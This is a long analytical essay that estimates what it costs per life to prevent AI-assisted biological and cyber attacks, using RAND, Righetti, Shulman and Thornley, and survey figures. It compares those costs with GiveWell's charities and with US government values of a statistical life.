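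Ajeya Cotra's estimates in *Ajeya's quick takes* (2025) fit the conclusion. She put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, which would make biology 3–13% of the two combined. These figures do not show how much of the biological risk depends on AI, and they measure existential risk rather than deaths among people alive today.

For a near-termist, biology's share of deaths can be misleading because it depends heavily on misalignment risk. Suppose misuse of biology kills 12,000 people a year and attacks on hospitals kill 1,200. With no misalignment risk, biology accounts for about 90% of these deaths. If misalignment also causes the 300 million expected deaths implied by the 2022 calculation, biology's share over thirty years falls to about 0.1%, even though attackers kill just as many people.

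## Finding what work the argument supports and what it costs per life

By most estimates, misuse before transformative AI would kill far fewer people than misalignment, but preventing it could still deserve priority if it were cheap enough. The cost depends on which work is funded, and much of the work that would protect people from AI-assisted attacks has little to do with AI.

### The work that would prevent deaths

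*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report in which RAND recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The measures are meant to keep dangerous information and weapon materials from attackers, detect signs of misuse, and deter attacks. RAND counts public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because a virus is a poor weapon if doctors can contain it quickly.

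The table compares several kinds of work that the misuse argument might support, along with alignment research, which people often mean by "reducing AI risk."

| Work | Whom or what it guards against | Worth funding without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Attackers who use models that a developer controls | No |
| Limits on access to dangerous biological data | Attackers with or without AI | Perhaps |
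| Screening of DNA orders | Attackers who have to buy genetic material | Probably, on a smaller scale |
| Outbreak detection, vaccines and protective equipment | Every epidemic, natural or deliberate | Yes |
| Cyber defence | Criminals and states, with or without AI | Yes |
| Alignment research | AI systems with aims that nobody intended | No |

Righetti lists several safeguards that developers could use if a model crossed his thresholds soon. Classifiers screen conversations for dangerous requests, data filtering keeps hazardous material out of a model's training, and structured access gives only approved users the riskiest abilities. He compares this approach to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. Attackers can remove many of these protections from open-weight models, though he notes that researchers are working on some that would suit those models too.

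Limiting access also has drawbacks. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Owens that openly available biological tools and data are more worrying than the ones companies keep private, but scientists use the same data to look for cures. Guerra proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets that would most help an attacker. If companies keep their strongest AI models to themselves, power becomes more concentrated, and outsiders get less warning of what the models can do.

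Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. This screening would hinder attackers even without AI, but AI may account for most of the screening's value. In Righetti's model, lone attackers kill 2,000 people a year without AI, and AI adds another 12,000 deaths. If screening stopped the same share of both, six in seven of the people it saved would have been put at risk by AI. If AI made attackers only 1.32 times as likely to succeed, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggests, about one in four of the people saved would have been put at risk by AI (0.32 ÷ 1.32).

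AI adds much less to the value of outbreak detection, vaccines and protective equipment. Natural respiratory pandemics kill an estimated 2.5 million people in an average year, so another 12,000 deaths from AI would increase the deaths these defenses could prevent by only about 0.5%. Anyone who thinks AI makes them worth buying should already have wanted to buy them for natural pandemics.

Cyber defence also has a strong case without AI, mainly because attacks are so expensive. The deaths alone would justify little spending by the standards of global health donors, who pay around $5,000 to save a life. If AI-enabled ransomware adds 120 deaths a year in the United States, which is a generous guess, preventing all of them would be worth $600,000 a year to such a donor. That would not buy much protection when spread over thousands of hospitals.

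The misuse argument supports alignment research least, because none of the deaths counted so far come from misalignment, and better alignment can help attackers. A near-termist who wants to fund alignment research needs the usual argument for it instead.

### Biosecurity or AI safety

If the best responses to misuse are mostly biosecurity measures, calling this an argument for prioritizing AI risk seems misleading. Recent policy proposals give this objection some support. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds AI as the sixteenth technology priority in an existing biodefence programme. The commission wants the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics, medical countermeasures such as vaccines, forensic methods for tracing an attack, and tests and safeguards for AI models. Only the tests and safeguards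 are AI safety work in the usual sense.

Physical controls can also work when an attacker gets good advice from an unprotected model. The attacker still needs DNA, equipment and materials, and suppliers can watch for suspicious orders. This depends on the dangerous steps requiring things that suppliers sell and can trace, so it would work less well if people could make DNA cheaply at home.

But the objection is stronger for some items in the table than for others. It is convincing for vaccines and outbreak detection, where AI hardly changes the benefit. It is weaker for DNA screening, since AI could turn a minor precaution into an important one, and it does not apply to safeguards on AI models. Someone who accepts the misuse argument therefore has reason to fund model safeguards, which are part of AI safety, and DNA screening, which is part of biosecurity. Whether either deserves priority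 depends on how many deaths it prevents per dollar.

### How far experts think safeguards would help

The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed two sets of precautions. Companies would keep the parameters of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

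These precautions would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or nearly nine tenths. If they prevented the same share of the 12,000 deaths in Righetti's model, they would save about 10,700 lives a year.

The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The experts assumed that governments and companies had put the laws and safeguards in place, but capable open-weight models are already in circulation. The 0.4% is also for all the precautions combined, so it doesn't separate the effect of AI safety from that of biosecurity.

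Another survey suggests a smaller effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports further results from the 272 researchers who ranked 24 AI risks. They gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if people make efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% if they do not. Those efforts would therefore cut the risk by at least two fifths, compared with nearly nine tenths of the added risk in the institute's survey. The researchers may have been picturing the efforts they expected rather than strict laws. Their definition of a catastrophe was also broader, covering anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so an attack that killed nobody could count.

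### What a global health donor would pay

GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, provides the usual standard for comparison. According to averages that GiveWell (2021) updated in November 2025, its top charities save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for malaria medication
- $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children
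- $5,500 for mosquito nets.

A more recent figure is similar. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 financial year will save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. This slightly overstates the cost per life of its life-saving grants, because the $427 million includes grants not meant mainly to reduce deaths, and the estimate excludes any lives those grants save.

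Cutting 12,000 added deaths a year by 1% would save 120 lives. At $5,000 a life, that justifies spending $600,000 a year, and preventing all 12,000 deaths would justify $60 million. For comparison, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes a $62.6 million grant for mosquito nets in three Nigerian states and the capital territory. At GiveWell's average cost for nets, that grant would save about 11,400 lives.

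The table shows how these limits change with the estimate of deaths.

| Estimate of added deaths | Deaths a year | Worth of a 1% cut each year | Worth of preventing them all each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial | 1,200 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Mixture of uplift levels | 4,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Righetti, medians | 12,000 | $600,000 | $60 million |
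| Means estimated from Righetti's ranges | 50,000 | $2.5 million | $250 million |
| Righetti, top of the range | 305,000 | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Clancy, experts | 3.2 million | $160 million | $16 billion |

The next donation may not save lives as cheaply as the average one. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical charity that spends its first $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 a life, and its next $2 million where malaria is less common, at $8,000 a life. A donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 a life, although the average over the full $3 million is about $6,700.

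GiveWell's own grants vary in the same way. In 2025 it generally considered grants at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the average grant was about sixteen times as cost-effective. The least cost-effective grants it accepted may therefore have cost around twice the average per life saved, or about $10,000, if they had the same kinds of benefits. Reid expects the new $3.5 billion to make further grants somewhat less cost-effective, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

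At $10,000 a life, the 1% cut would justify $1.2 million a year instead of $600,000. Counting years of life would lower the amount, because GiveWell's charities mostly save young children. A child saved from malaria might gain 60 years, while an average American who died in an epidemic would lose about 44. Neither correction is large compared with the difference between what donors and governments will pay to save a life.

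### Why a government would pay more

Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of $8.75 million per life. At that value, a 1% cut is worth about $1 billion a year, 1,750 times its value to the donor.

The $8.75 million is the value of a statistical life, which agencies calculate from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If the average person would pay $875 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 people would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death among them. Agencies estimate what people will pay by asking them, or by observing how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs.

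A government uses this value to judge whether its citizens would rather have the protection or the money, while the donor needs to know whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. The same measure can therefore be worth funding for a government but not for a donor. For example, paying $1 million to save an American life is a good deal for taxpayers who value it at $8.75 million, but the same money could save about 200 lives through GiveWell's charities.

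Righetti's calculation also applies an American value to deaths anywhere in the world, where many governments would use a lower one. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if the deaths were spread evenly, about 480 of the 12,000 would be American. Preventing 1% of those would be worth about $42 million a year to a US government that counted only its own citizens.

That figure counts only an epidemic's deaths, not its other losses. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States a total of $16 trillion. The pandemic killed about 20 million people worldwide, so the United States lost about $800,000 for each death worldwide. If AI-assisted epidemics had the same ratio of American losses to global deaths, 12,000 deaths a year would cost the United States about $9.6 billion a year.

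| Who pays | What counts | Worth of a 1% cut each year |
|---|---|---|
| Global health donor | All deaths, at $5,000 each | $600,000 |
| US government | American deaths, at $8.75 million each | $42 million |
| US government | All American losses, scaled from COVID-19 | $96 million |
| Government that values all lives equally | All deaths, at $8.75 million each | $1 billion |

Even on the narrowest view, the US government should pay seventy times as much as the donor. A measure that costs $20 million a year and cuts the added deaths by 1% would be worth funding for the government but a poor use of charitable money.

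### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of reasoning to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter at all. They avoid the longtermist argument because it would justify imposing extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept. Their own argument has five steps:

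1. A set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. The measures would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average among 330 million Americans.
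4. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Governments treat later benefits as worth less. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and loses value at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion now, which is more than the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those years leaves $517 billion in benefits, so the measures still pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think most of their assumptions are too cautious. If the measures reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the government used its central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

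Shulman and Thornley's argument excludes some projects that longtermists favor. Refuges designed to help survivors rebuild civilization, for example, would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley say that governments should fund these only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

The same measures look much less attractive to a global health donor. At $400 billion for 181,500 lives, they cost about $2.2 million per American life saved. If we count lives worldwide, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves five million expected lives at $80,000 each. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. That is still about three times GiveWell's average cost per life saved, though the most cost-effective of these measures should cost less.

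The second step has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture, but it is not evidence that the measures would prevent catastrophes that often.

The risk estimates behind it are also uncertain. About 94% of the spending that Shulman and Thornley itemize is for biological defenses. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over a century, or about 0.3% per decade. The defenses would have to prevent a third of that to achieve the whole reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley argue that the relevant risk is higher, because a pandemic could kill five billion people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. But someone who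 agrees with Thorstad that Ord's figure is greatly exaggerated could still think that the measures would reduce the risk by much less than 0.1 points.

### A case for biosecurity that does not need AI

Shulman and Thornley have a second argument that avoids this problem. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year to the United States (0.2% of $16 trillion). The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so this benefit alone would justify funding them.

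The margin is small, and the reduction of a fifth is again a judgment. But the $16 trillion was based on an early projection of 625,000 American deaths, and the United States has since confirmed more than 1.2 million. Using the Center for Global Development's estimate, which implies a 2.7% annual risk of another such pandemic, would make the case much stronger.

AI adds little to the case for these defenses. If a COVID-sized pandemic kills 20 million people, reducing the yearly risk of one by 0.2 percentage points saves an average of 40,000 lives a year worldwide. If the measures also cut the 12,000 deaths from AI-assisted attacks by a fifth, they would save another 2,400. That lowers the cost per life from about $750,000 to about $710,000. At either cost, the US government has reason to buy the defenses, and a global health donor has reason not to pay for them directly.

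Shulman and Thornley's budget also lists the costs of particular kinds of work. The table shows how many lives each kind would have to save, ignoring its other benefits, to be as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities or to pass the US government's test.

| Work | Cost a year | Lives a year needed at $5,000 each | Lives a year needed at $8.75 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $80 million | 16,000 | 9 |
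| AI safety research and governance | Up to $1 billion | 200,000 | 114 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory for the United States | $12.2 billion | 2.4 million | 1,400 |
| Biodefence in the 2023 federal budget request | $17.6 billion | 3.5 million | 2,000 |

The Nucleic Acid Observatory is a proposed network that would look for unusual genetic material in wastewater and waterways, so that officials could detect a new pathogen without knowing what to test for. It would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run, averaged over ten years. To compete with GiveWell on cost per life saved, it would have to prevent almost all deaths from natural respiratory pandemics. These prices are several years old and are for a nationwide network. A smaller one might detect most outbreaks for far less.

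In Righetti's central scenario, even ending misuse by lone attackers would not justify any of these programmes at $5,000 a life. Each programme would have to save at least 16,000 lives a year, and ending this misuse would save fewer. AI safety research could still be worth funding because it might also reduce the risk from misalignment. Ten years of it would cost $10 billion, enough for a global health donor to save two million lives. To match that, the research would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.04 percentage points.

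### Comparisons that make prevention look cheap

Other calculations give far lower costs. One rough comparison that counted only people alive now estimated that saving a life costs $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through preventing biological catastrophes and $4,500 through global health. On these figures, AI safety saves lives at one-twelfth the cost of global health, so the case for prioritizing it doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

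The figure of $375 per life assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and that spending another $100 million a year for thirty years would reduce the risk of one by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%. The spending would total $3 billion and save eight million lives in expectation.

Almost all of that benefit comes from preventing human extinction. If $100 million a year instead reduced deaths from AI misuse by 1%, it would save 120 lives a year at about $830,000 each. That would be worthwhile at Righetti's valuation of $8.75 million per life, but it is more than 160 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. An argument that leaves out transformative AI and misalignment therefore cannot rely on the $375 figure.

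The comparison also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for reducing existential risk in general, based on a proposal that funders pay between $100 million and $1 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Critics objected that this is a funding bar, the most that someone proposed to pay, and does not show that any project achieves that much for the money. They also argued that the bar already assumed concern for future people. The person who proposed it replied that it reflected how much money longtermist donors had to spend. The range does follow from counting only present deaths, since 0.01% of eight billion people is 800,000. But near-termists cannot learn what protection actually costs from the price longtermists are willing to pay.

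The figure for biosecurity depends on an even larger adjustment. In a paper on cost-effective biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk of a biological existential catastrophe by 1% of its current level. If that risk is 3% over the century, as Ord estimates, the spending saves 2.4 million present lives at about $104,000 each. Because the paper described its assumption as conservative, the comparison allowed for the possibility that biosecurity is ten to a hundred times as cost-effective, and used the most favorable figure of about $1,000 per life. This adjustment lowers biosecurity's cost per life from about twenty times that of global health to less than a quarter of it.

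Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted future generations. They assumed that ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years, so even a tiny reduction in risk would save an enormous number of years of life. Their estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00016% to 2% per century. If we count only people alive now, the cost per life saved is about $150,000 at the highest risk estimate and $1.9 billion at the lowest.

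The assumption looks even worse when we apply it to misuse. Cutting 12,000 deaths a year by 1% for twenty years would save 2,400 lives. If this cost $250 billion, each life saved would cost more than $100 million, which is too much even for a government that valued every life in the world at $8.75 million.

The comparison thus assumed that a 1% reduction costs $3 billion for AI and $250 billion for biology, though nobody has measured either figure. Some of the difference may be real, since fewer people work on AI safety and the first projects in a new field can be the best. If so, later money will achieve less. One critic of the comparison guessed that donations after the first billion dollars might do only a tenth to a hundredth as much good. The $375 would then rise to between $3,750 and $37,500, and global health could again be the cheaper way to save lives.

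### How much leverage a donor would need

A donor can persuade a government or company to pay for protection, which can cost much less than the protection itself. The donor's leverage is the amount of money moved per dollar donated. If Shulman and Thornley's measures save lives at $80,000 each, a donor would match GiveWell's $5,000 a life by moving $16 of government money per dollar. At $16,000 a life, about $3 would be enough. For a measure that barely passes the government's test, at $8.75 million a life, each dollar would have to move $1,750.

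This treats the government's money as free, which is nearly right if the government would otherwise spend it on American road safety. A million dollars saves about a ninth of a life at $8.75 million a life, compared with 12 lives at $80,000 each. But if the money came out of the budget for vaccines in poor countries, the campaign could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

Money spent campaigning for regulation achieves more because companies pay most of the cost of the regulation. Consider a hypothetical $2 million campaign with a 10% chance of bringing in a DNA screening law five years early. If the law cut AI-assisted deaths by a tenth, it would prevent 1,200 deaths a year in Righetti's central scenario, or 6,000 over the five years. With a 10% chance of success, the campaign would save 600 lives on average, at about $3,300 each.

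Research on AI itself might be as cost-effective. METR put the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial at $1.9 million. Suppose another trial has a 10% chance of persuading developers to adopt safeguards a year sooner, and those safeguards halve the added deaths. The trial would also save 600 lives, at about $3,200 each.

| Added deaths a year | Cost per life, screening campaign | Cost per life, laboratory trial |
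|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $33,000 | $32,000 |
| 4,000 | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| 12,000 | $3,300 | $3,200 |

The chances of success are invented, so the table shows only what a donor would have to believe to favor these projects. Both beat GiveWell's average cost per life if AI helps attackers as much as Righetti's scenario assumes, but do clearly worse if it helps only as much as the 2025 trial suggests. The proposed trial could also show which level is closer to the truth. If AI turned out to give attackers little help, developers could relax safeguards that hinder legitimate scientists.

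People can also use leverage to fight malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, roughly fifty times as many as the 12,000 in Righetti's scenario. Governments have recently cut foreign aid, and persuading one to restore its malaria funding might save lives for much less than $5,000 each. We should therefore compare a campaign against AI misuse with the best campaigns in global health, which is a harder test than comparing it with GiveWell's average cost of delivering nets and medicine.
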